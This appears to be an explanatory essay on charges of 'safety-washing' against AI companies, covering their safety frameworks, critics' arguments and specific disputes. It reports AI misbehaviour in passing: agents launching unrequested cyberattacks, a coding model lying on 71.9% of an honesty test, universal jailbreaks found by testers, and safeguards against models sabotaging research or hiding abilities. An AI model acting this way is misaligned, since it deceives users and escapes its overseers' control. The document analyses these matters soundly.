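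| Capability presented as safety | A claim of progress on safety that greater capability is enough to explain | A safety improvement beyond what greater capability predicts, such as a gain in a model whose general ability stayed the same |

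## Which company documents have drawn the charge, and what did the critics say?

Between 2023 and 2026, critics aimed the charge mainly at an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, the first responsible scaling policies, two strategy papers from 2025, and two essays by Anthropic's chief executive. Most described a gap between a company's words and its conduct, but few used the word "safety-washing". Some alleged something different, such as an attempt to shut out competitors, which can be true even of a company that is as careful as it appears.

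### "Planning for AGI and beyond"

In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published Sam Altman's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that OpenAI would act as if the risks were existential and would grow more cautious as its systems approached AGI. Until then, it would keep releasing increasingly powerful models so that society could adjust while the stakes were low. It would change course if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. Altman also favoured independent audits and cited a clause in OpenAI's charter that commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI first.

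The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change. In the imaginary statement, ExxonMobil has talked to all the top environmentalists and promises to do everything they want once climate change "starts to be a real threat". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company promises to behave responsibly when its product becomes dangerous.
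2. It gives no date or test for that moment, and will decide for itself when the moment has come.
3. It expresses no regret about its past conduct and plans no change in its present conduct.
4. It is hard to think of an honest view of the world in which all of that conduct is fine and a complete reversal later is also necessary.
5. So the company may be lying, or its profits may bias it towards waiting for a final proof that never arrives.

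Alexander did not call this safety-washing, but steps 1 to 3 describe an impression of care that nothing yet supports, and in step 5 he offers both deliberate deception and biased judgement as explanations.

ExxonMobil never made the statement, so the comparison adds no evidence about OpenAI. It relies on the reader's distrust of oil companies. The argument depends on step 4, and Alexander raised the obvious objection that every half-degree of warming does some harm, whereas AI might do very little harm until it reaches a certain level of ability. If so, a company could honestly build harmless chatbots now and become careful later.

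Alexander answered that harmless chatbots use up the time researchers have to learn how to control superintelligence. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, but moved their estimate to 2031 after OpenAI's advances. That cut the researchers' time from twenty years to eight, although Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted. In the ExxonMobil story, the company would have invented a super-oil that flooded the world's cities before anyone could finish building solar power.

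Altman had already given OpenAI's reply in his essay, arguing that people prepare better when they have real systems to study and progress is gradual. Alexander objected that this argument supports a much slower schedule, in which a company releases one model, then waits until society has adapted and researchers have learned what they can before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

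He then offered better arguments for OpenAI's position, guessing at what its staff might believe. In the most important one, a careful company is two years ahead of its careless rivals. Slowing down now would use up that lead and give researchers two more years with weak chatbots, whereas slowing down just before dangerous systems appear would give them two more years with the systems that matter. On this argument, the company should go at full speed today so that it can stop later, which is the conduct described in step 4 as hard to explain.

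Alexander doubted that OpenAI had any such lead to save. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of GPT, and small startups soon matched OpenAI's image generator. By his figures, if OpenAI's work had brought superintelligence forward by twelve years to gain a two-year lead, each year of that lead would have to be worth six ordinary years of research to justify the trade. But the argument about a lead is coherent, and somebody at OpenAI could have believed it. The ExxonMobil comparison therefore shows that OpenAI owed the public an explanation, but not that its promise was insincere. Alexander found the promise more believable from OpenAI than it would be from an oil company. He recommended that people thank OpenAI, hold it to its promises, and keep preparing for a betrayal.

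Altman sent a draft of the essay to Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had worked on the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. Soares returned detailed comments, which he later published beside the draft and final wording, leaving out some passages at Altman's request. He agreed with much of the essay, but told Altman that its central plan of continuous release looked like "a rationalization for continuing to do the fun/cool work" of making AI more powerful. This is the accusation that incentives distorted judgement, again made without the word "safety-washing".

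Altman revised the draft in response to the criticism. It had said that releasing weaker systems would "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right, and he changed the word to "minimize". When Soares complained that he couldn't quite tell what the promise to change course meant, Altman added three words to specify that it referred to plans "around continuous deployment". After Soares wrote that capability was running far ahead of alignment, Altman added a sentence about the importance of raising the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. Soares concluded that Altman had reworded the essay to accommodate more points of view, including his, without changing his mind on the important disagreements. He thought OpenAI was not on track to live up to "the admirable phrases in this post".

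Few companies send a draft to one of their harshest critics, and a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to expect a favourable review from Soares. The edits are weaker evidence of sincerity, because a tactful executive who disagreed with Soares and one who cared only about the reception would both soften the wording and keep the plan.

### Responsible scaling policies

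A company can answer the complaint about an indefinite future by naming the moment in advance. Anthropic tried this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the frontier safety frameworks. ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, promoted the general idea that a developer should state how much capability it can handle with its current safeguards and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 covers models that could contribute to serious misuse, and ASL-4 covers roughly those that might escape and copy themselves. The 2023 policy set out requirements for ASL-3 and left most of those for ASL-4 until later.

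Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety community who wanted companies to stop scaling up their models, wrote that the policies "have 'safety-washing' spelled all over them". Anthropic had limited its policy to cases in which a model directly causes large-scale devastation. Ellen read this as letting the company keep scaling as long as its own staff and trustees did not consider that risk high enough. He also objected that Anthropic was inventing a new system of risk management, and urging governments to adopt it, when more comprehensive ones existed. He thought the public would feel safer while the companies avoided accountability.

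Readers can check Ellen's specific point about self-judgement against the policy. But he also believed that larger models become exponentially harder to keep safe, and that the only workable option was not to build them. That belief, like Dobbe's objection to "safe frontier models", would count against any scaling policy, however strict.

Connor Leahy, head of the London AI company Conjecture, made the charge in the weeks before the summit at Bletchley Park. He said the policies offered something that "looks like something was done", so that politicians could go home satisfied, when "the actual policy is nothing". That description is very close to the definition of safety-washing. He also accused the companies of trying to capture the summit and preserve an unregulated race. ControlAI, a campaign group that people from Conjecture had launched, ran advertisements against the policies.

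A commenter who had no settled view on the policies replied that ControlAI was itself misleading people. He gave three examples:

- ControlAI quoted Amodei as putting the chance of human extinction at one in four. Amodei had actually given a range of 10 to 25 per cent for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation.
- ControlAI said companies could opt out if they thought a competitor might beat them. Anthropic's exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and it required consultation with governments and a public justification as far as possible.
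- ControlAI said companies could decide freely when to ignore their policies. Anthropic had promised to consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust, five people with no financial interest in the company, before changing its policy.

The commenter disclosed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for his employer's work. His corrections hold for the 2023 text, which ControlAI misdescribed. His second example holds up less well now, because Anthropic's 2026 revision includes a "significant lead" condition that brings the policy fairly close to ControlAI's description.

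Simeon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, objected to the name "responsible scaling". Several experts had told him that ASL-3 systems might carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. He argued that a company that accepted such odds should call its policy "catastrophic scaling", because the word "responsible" was misleading policymakers. He also said that when someone criticised Anthropic's actual policy, its defenders would describe the ideal policy it might become, or say that this was only version one. Campos asked for an example of a field in which voluntary rules had become ambitious within five years; in aviation, that had taken decades and many crashes.

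The defenders did not claim that the existing policies were enough. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had housed ARC Evals, argued that they reduced risk and could become the basis for effective regulation. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, presented a good policy as a better kind of pause, with stated conditions for stopping and resuming. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but he called the policies a "robustly good compromise" with people who saw things differently. Campos pointed out that people who wanted more caution than Karnofsky had not agreed to this compromise. Karnofsky replied that he had meant people who wanted less caution, because a compromise with them was most likely to produce progress. He added that company policies usually change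 faster than industry standards.

*What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue from the same autumn between two people in the field, covers these questions at length. One felt that Anthropic's policy had no real "teeth" and that its most crucial decisions were an IOU. The sceptic felt the same about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because a supermajority of shareholders could overrule it and Anthropic had not said how large the majority had to be. The other agreed about the IOU but still wanted written policies. Outsiders can argue with a policy once it is on paper, and employees can use it to object internally or to blow the whistle.

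They then estimated whether Anthropic would follow through. The more optimistic of the two gave about a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and reasonably specific safeguards within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 in the meantime. The sceptic roughly agreed but worried about the other 40 per cent, in which the policy would have won Anthropic the support of safety advocates and got critics "off of Anthropic's back" without producing the tests and safeguards. That outcome would be safety-washing in all but name, and in 2023 neither of them could tell from the document alone whether the charge was true.

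The sceptic also pointed out that a company can write a policy either to predict what it will do or to commit itself to doing it. If people treat every sentence as a promise that the company can't take back, its lawyers and executives will promise very little, and readers will learn less about what its leaders think. A sincere company therefore has a reason to leave the hardest decisions out of its policy. The sceptic suggested asking developers for plain "conditional pause commitments" that state when they would stop and when they would resume.

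### The strategy papers of 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI published "How we think about safety and alignment", which described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected a sudden jump to AGI, and so had treated GPT-2 more cautiously than its power warranted. It had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on that release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He said the staged release had been an early example of learning from deployment and was reasonable given what people knew in 2019. He suspected that OpenAI was using the new account to set up a burden of proof, under which it would treat concerns as alarmist unless somebody produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He did not use the word "safety-washing", but in his view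 OpenAI had made its past caution look excessive so that less caution would look sensible. Although Brundage knew the release first-hand, he was inferring why OpenAI retold the story as it did.

Google DeepMind followed in April with "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a paper of about 145 pages that concentrates on misuse and on models pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that AGI was too poorly defined to evaluate scientifically. That criticism concerns the paper's adequacy, not the sincerity of DeepMind's researchers.

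### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Altman's essay had said that caution would be needed in the future. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the time for it had come, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task. Amodei warned that a more capable swarm with the same lack of restraint might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

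Amodei proposed that outside evaluators get continuing, employee-like access to every frontier developer, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these. Amodei specified that pacing progress did not mean halting training, and he noted that earlier warnings had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

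Legum found the remedies weak and saw no sign of Anthropic slowing down. He also reported a more specific theory from the venture capitalist Roger McNamee. Chinese companies were offering many of the same capabilities at a fraction of the price, often as open models that anyone can download. McNamee believed that Anthropic and OpenAI were "in a panic mode" and that they hoped the government would ban these competitors in the name of safety. He had no document or witness to support this. Amodei's three steps do not include such a ban, although a strict common standard might have a similar effect on a company that could not meet it.

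Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, made a more careful case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat" to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. Karpf also argues that Anthropic was winning the race and that every proposal in Amodei's essay would help it. The essay gives him some support. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage", so his proposal would not require Anthropic to give up its position.

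Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic who earned a fifth of what the neighbouring engineers earned would eventually apply for a job there. An evaluator paid properly by Anthropic's investors would depend on them. Karpf thought the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent.

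This is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme. But Amodei had asked governments to require the same access at other companies, so Karpf was wrong to describe the plan simply as an industry regulating itself. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and include a further provision for pacing. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and listed voluntary measures, including a delay in training its next model.

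David Sacks attacked the essays from the other direction. He co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace liability for harmful products. A company that believes its own warnings could stop on its own, but that would leave the race to competitors who might be less careful. Both Amodei's case for coordination and any real cartel's rest on this difficulty.

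Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies use rules to protect themselves. His argument was about fixed costs, which large developers can absorb, especially if they sell a single family of models. As an invented example, if assessing one model cost $5 million, a developer with one model family and $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025 per cent of that revenue on assessment. A small company that builds forty custom models for business customers would need $200 million. This difference is why Sacks said the rules would not work for the "long tail of small custom models".

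The argument fails if the law exempts those models, and Amodei described his outline as legislation for frontier AI. The argument is somewhat stronger if legislators set a low threshold. They might do so because, as VandeHei and Allen report, safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. So whether the plan would protect Anthropic from startups depends largely on the threshold, which readers can examine without guessing at anyone's motives.

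Even if Sacks is right, he has not shown that Anthropic is safety-washing, since a company might follow all the precautions it recommends while recommending them because its competitors can't afford them.

*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports a broader suspicion and the companies' replies to it. Experts and former government evaluators said that the developers were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply shows consistency, but a company with a long-standing commercial interest in regulation would also be consistent. OpenAI's reply bears more directly on the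 charge because it describes something the company did.

### The charge that companies exaggerate the danger

Other critics accuse the same companies of making AI look more dangerous than it is. Uljan Sharka, whose company Domyn is building an open model for the European Union, told Axios in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were purposely lying about safety. "This is a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation," he said. Sharka believes that AI has stopped improving and that the companies train their supposedly autonomous agents to behave alarmingly (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). He says the warnings hold up the companies' valuations before they sell shares, and a slowdown would give them time to build something that matches the hype.

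Sharka runs a competitor, and his evidence was his own experience building such systems, which he called "digital books" that do what people tell them. Anthropic and OpenAI replied that their fears came from private tests and from models he had never seen. The public can't fully check that reply either, but it can check the claim that AI has stopped improving, which is false. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but cryptographers with no shares in Anthropic were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group.

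A milder version of the charge doesn't require anyone to be lying. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that a warning about extinction also advertises extraordinary power. In 2023, Alexander quoted the writer Brian Chau making the same point, that a company sounds both modest and innovative when it confesses that its products might take over the world, whereas boasting of innovation sounds self-promoting. This explains why a company might like giving such warnings, but it doesn't show that they are untrue, since an explosives manufacturer would also have a commercial reason to tell customers, truthfully, that its product is powerful.

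Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and weapons of war while executives get rich. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that militaries already use AI systems to kill people, and that talk of existential risk makes such dangers a lower priority. Khlaaf's "veneer of safety" is a similar objection, but to Anthropic's rewritten policy rather than the essays. In the news story that the AI Now Institute excerpts, she calls the rewrite a "strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". The story also mentions that people had misused Claude for fraud schemes, malware and a theft of Mexican government data. None of these three critics called this "safety-washing", but their point is close to the one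 Dobbe made with that term in 2023.

Scott Alexander returned to the subject in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which argued against the theories that the companies had staged the alarm, whether to advertise, to distract or to capture regulators. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10 per cent or higher. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a recorded debate about superintelligence destroying humanity.

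The 2013 debate is the hardest of these facts for Sharka to explain, because nobody can inflate the valuation of a company that does not exist. The resignations also support Alexander's case, since people who leave give up money by speaking. Alexander overstates his case slightly by counting Hinton among the experts unaffiliated with big companies, since Hinton worked for Google until he resigned. Still, Alexander shows that the fear is real and widely shared. That leaves open whether Anthropic is as careful as such a fear would require, or whether it uses a sincere fear to obtain convenient rules. Alexander's defense of Amodei's sincerity in 2026 is consistent with his earlier comparison of OpenAI to ExxonMobil. In 2023 he was asking whether a company would act on the danger, and in 2026 he was asking whether companies had invented it.

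The accusers have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, contends that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have been spreading the claim that safety warnings are a "psyop", or psychological operation. Sharka sells an alternative to the American models, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who says he is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Nearly everyone in the debate has an interest, and that alone does not refute what they say.

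### Why the critics cannot all be right

Taken together, the objections to Amodei's call for a slowdown, and to the warnings that went with it, look like a mass of evidence against Anthropic. Set side by side, they conflict:

| Critic | The catastrophic danger | What is wrong with the call to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Legum | "Supposed" | The measures are weak and Anthropic is carrying on as before |
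| Karpf | Amodei sincerely fears it | The measures all help Anthropic, and the industry should not design its own rules |
| Sacks | Overblown: "becoming a panic", as he put it in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* | Companies want a cartel and an approval system that small firms can't afford |
| Sharka | A lie | It supports valuations and buys time |
| Lennard | A distraction | It hides the harm that AI is already doing |

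Sharka and Karpf contradict each other about what Amodei believes. If he believes the warnings, he may be wrong or self-serving, but he is not telling a "big lie".

Legum and Sacks disagree about the remedies, since rules too weak to restrain anybody cannot also keep startups out of the market. The two charges fit together only if the rules would cost Anthropic little and everyone else a lot. Karpf alleges something close to this when he says that Amodei wants the government to impose testing that Anthropic already does. That combined charge is coherent but new, and whoever makes it has to prove both parts. Legum was judging the September essay. The November outline includes the power to block a model, which a critic would have to address before calling the outline weak.

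The critics disagree most sharply about the danger itself. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic employee whose resignation preceded the September essay, accused the company of "gambling with our lives". If Sharka is right, there was no gamble, and failing to slow down does the public very little harm. A company could still be guilty of both exaggerating the danger and overstating its precautions. But nobody can consistently cite Coxon's resignation as proof that Anthropic is reckless and Sharka's interview as proof that there is no danger.

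Contradictory criticism doesn't clear Anthropic, though executives sometimes take criticism from opposite sides as a sign that they have found the sensible middle. Two contradictory accusations can't both be true, but one could be exactly right, or they could easily both be false. The critics can't be added together, because out of five, at most two or three agree on any particular failing. To judge that failing, a reader needs the evidence on it. For the dispute between Legum and Sacks, most of that evidence will be in the text of a bill: which models it covers, what an assessment costs, and whether anyone can stop Anthropic from training its next model.

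## Is a vague or unfalsifiable document a sign of safety-washing?

A company's safety commitment is vague if it does not tell readers what the company will do, and unfalsifiable if nothing observable from outside would show that the company had broken it. Critics often use the two words as if they meant the same thing.

Vagueness and unfalsifiability are separate faults, and a commitment can have only one of them. A promise to publish something about safety before every release is vague, because one paragraph would satisfy it as well as 300 pages, but anyone can show a breach if the company releases a model and publishes nothing. A promise to delete a model within 24 hours if the company judges the risk unacceptable is specific about deletion, but no outsider could show a breach, because only the company knows what it has judged.

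Some real commitments are both vague and unfalsifiable. In its framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it determined that leaving the system running would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event". The word "may" makes the shutdown optional, and xAI alone determines whether the condition is met. It could therefore determine that a system posed this risk and leave it running without breaking the commitment.

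### Predictions and promises

Strategy documents contain both predictions and promises. "Our method will scale to more powerful models" is a prediction, and it can turn out false even if the company was honest and tried hard. A false prediction shows poor judgement at most, unless the company knew better when it made it. "We will pause if a model can do this" is a promise, which is broken only if the company doesn't pause when a model can do it. Somebody has to decide not to pause, and that person can be asked to explain why.

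A prediction becomes falsifiable when the company names a result that would count against it. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with a new coding model, does not do this. OpenAI considered the danger from undiscovered universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many different requests) acceptably small, mainly because finding one "will be challenging". But it also reported that expert testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours of attacking one layer of the safeguards, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries at each request, that jailbreak worked on 78 per cent of a set of requests that OpenAI had supplied.

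Ten hours may well be challenging for a criminal without the institute's skills. If OpenAI had predicted that a skilled team would need at least 100 hours, the institute's result would have refuted that before the model came out. Because OpenAI gave no figure, no result could refute its claim. But OpenAI did publish the numbers that let a reader raise this objection, and a company trying to hide a weakness would have had good reason to leave them out.

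### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study comes from SaferAI, the nonprofit run by Simeon Campos, a co-author who had attacked the name "responsible scaling" in 2023.

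Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two more checked every score for consistency. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they recorded a score, quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement. A company got 0 per cent if it did not mention the subject, 10 for barely acknowledging it, 25 for addressing it partly, 50 for a decent account with important gaps, and 75, 90 or 100 for progressively fuller accounts. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and then gave four areas equal weight.

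Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and OpenAI came second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, xAI 16 and Cohere, in last place, 8. The median was 18. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Area | Median | Best provisions combined | One of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | No company scored above 10% on finding kinds of risk nobody had listed |
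| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | The median was 6% for measures against loss of control |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit |

These are low marks against a deliberately demanding standard, so 34 per cent does not mean that Anthropic is a third as safe as it should be. The scoring also involved judgement. Stelling and colleagues wrote that no company had set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, but xAI's August framework required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, which looks like one.

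Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without explaining why. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August, it no longer promised outside testing of safeguards and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities. Google DeepMind had defined one dangerous capability as speeding up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It replaced the example with the phrase "from historical rates". It also stopped naming the three internal councils that reviewed its decisions and referred to an "appropriate governance function" instead.

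The researchers accept that such changes might reflect something the companies had learned, or might affect only what they publish. An outsider can't tell without a log of the changes and the reasons for them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it published its reasoning at length, so critics of that change can at least respond to its reasons.

They also acknowledge that a study of documents cannot show what companies do. A careful company with a terse framework would score badly, and a careless one could score well by copying a better framework and ignoring it. For example, xAI had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card (its name for a system card). The researchers also did not judge whether a promised process was any good, and a company could define a capability threshold clearly but set it so high that no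 model would reach it.

Detailed promises can also be easy to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies with weaker models face less pressure to do what they write. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

The scores describe documents from 2025, and several companies have since rewritten theirs. Anthropic and Microsoft did so in February 2026. xAI (2026) revised its August framework in December, then put a new one into effect on 30 June. Meta has issued a second version of its framework under a new title, and OpenAI has added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*. Revisions don't always loosen the wording. Meta's first version covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while the second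 refers to models that would "substantially contribute" to one, which is a stricter rule because the threshold is lower.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, guided by more than 100 experts, found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also found that it was still uncertain how well the frameworks work, and that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies comply. Gallagher reports these findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks company promises.

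If every framework is fairly vague, vagueness is poor evidence against any one company. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of companies that are safety-washing and 90 per cent of sincere ones publish frameworks this vague. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a reader who thought there was a 25 per cent chance that a company was safety-washing should raise that to about 26 per cent. It is better evidence if a company weakens its framework without explanation, since a company that did so because it had learned something would usually have a reason to say what it had learned.

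### Giving a commitment a breach condition

A commitment can be firmly worded without specifying what would count as breaking it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists measures that the company "will implement" if a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold and cannot be mitigated". Meta could keep this promise while training a dangerous model for years, either by not assessing the model or by continuing to look for a way to mitigate the danger.

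One of the threats in Meta's earlier framework was a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network. Using that threat and invented figures, an editor could repair the promise one change at a time:

1. Replace "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" with "takes over our fully patched test network, without human help, in at least one of 20 attempts". A test result now triggers the promise, where before it took somebody's opinion about risk.
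2. Add that an outside evaluator runs the test before release and every three months during training. Meta can't avoid the trigger by not looking, and somebody outside the company knows the result.
3. Replace "cannot be mitigated" with "and still does so 30 days later with our safeguards switched on". This puts a deadline on the search for a fix.
4. Replace the list of measures with "we will not release the model or let staff use it until it passes". The public can see a release, and the evaluator can check internal use.
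5. Add that the evaluator publishes every result within 14 days. If the fifteenth day arrives with no result, something has gone wrong, and everyone knows it.
6. Add that Meta will not loosen the rule for any model already in training. Otherwise it could rewrite the promise in the week that the promise became expensive.

The finished version reads, "Before release, and every three months during training, an outside evaluator will test whether each model can take over our fully patched test network without human help, and will publish the result within 14 days. If a model succeeds in at least one of 20 attempts, and still does so 30 days later with our safeguards switched on, we will not release it or let staff use it until it passes. We will not loosen this rule for a model already in training."

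This is longer and duller than the original, but a reader could now tell if Meta broke it. The extra precision has drawbacks. One success in 20 might be the wrong threshold. The test network might soon be too easy, in which case Meta would have to hold back a model that posed little danger to real networks. A rule can also have a clear breach condition and still be lax. If the trigger were 20 successes in 20 attempts, outsiders could check Meta's compliance just as easily, but the public would get much less protection.

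### OpenAI's disputed safeguard

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level, but it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests, so OpenAI took the cautious view and added safeguards against misuse by hackers.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out a second set of safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), these are meant to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

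OpenAI had used that word before the story appeared. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" readers could think the framework required these safeguards whenever the company used a High-capability cyber model internally. OpenAI said it had meant them to apply only when that capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision.

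The timing of the note is evidence both for and against safety-washing. OpenAI disclosed the problem without waiting for a critic to find it, but it announced the narrower meaning along with the first model that the wider meaning would have covered.

Even on OpenAI's reading, outsiders can't readily check whether the company complied, because it had no settled test for the condition. OpenAI admitted that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to escape or to sabotage research. Yet the same card described the model's performance in simulated network attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". It also reported that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis.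 These results don't show that the model could have done what the safeguards were meant to prevent, but without a threshold it is hard to say what result would have convinced OpenAI that it could.

OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but acknowledged that this monitoring took place after the fact and would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal use. OpenAI had therefore not met the requirement as the Midas Project read the clause, though on OpenAI's own reading the requirement had not yet taken effect.

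Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the language was not ambiguous at all. Gallagher is defending an accusation made by the Midas Project, so this account is not neutral. But OpenAI's note supports part of it, since the company concedes that its wording could give readers the same impression it gave the Midas Project.

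Either a drafting mistake or a decision to pick whichever reading allowed the launch would explain all this. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing a draft or internal guide, written before the model existed, that gives the narrower meaning. Without such a document, the episode is good evidence that the rule was badly written but much weaker evidence that anyone intended to mislead.

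### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's framework contained a much clearer rule. As a condition for releasing a model, xAI required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test of honesty. MASK works in three steps:

1. The tester puts the model under pressure to lie. In an invented example, the model has to promote a product, and a customer asks whether the maker has ever recalled it.
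2. The tester asks about the same fact in a separate, neutral conversation to find out what the model believes.
3. The tester compares the answers. The model has lied if it holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it under pressure.

xAI dated its framework 20 August 2025. Six days later, its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported that a new coding model had a dishonesty rate, the share of all questions on which the model lied, of 71.9 per cent.

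The model was 21.9 percentage points over the limit, a gap too large for chance to explain. MASK has 1,000 questions, and if they behave like a random sample, chance would typically move a score near 50 per cent by about 1.6 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000)). The gap is nearly 14 times that.

In the model card, xAI wrote that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and few people were likely to use it as a general assistant. Gallagher describes this as an argument that the limit didn't apply. xAI's response was weaker than that, since it did not mention the limit. Earlier in the card, xAI had also said it ran general safety tests on the model because it "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". Gallagher adds that a model that lies may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding agents do.

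xAI could have tried another defence. At the end of the framework, it had written that for some types of release the benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. This exception is so broad that a lawyer might use it to deny that there was any breach. But xAI did not invoke it, and a reader who had seen only the numerical limit would reasonably have expected xAI to hold the model back.

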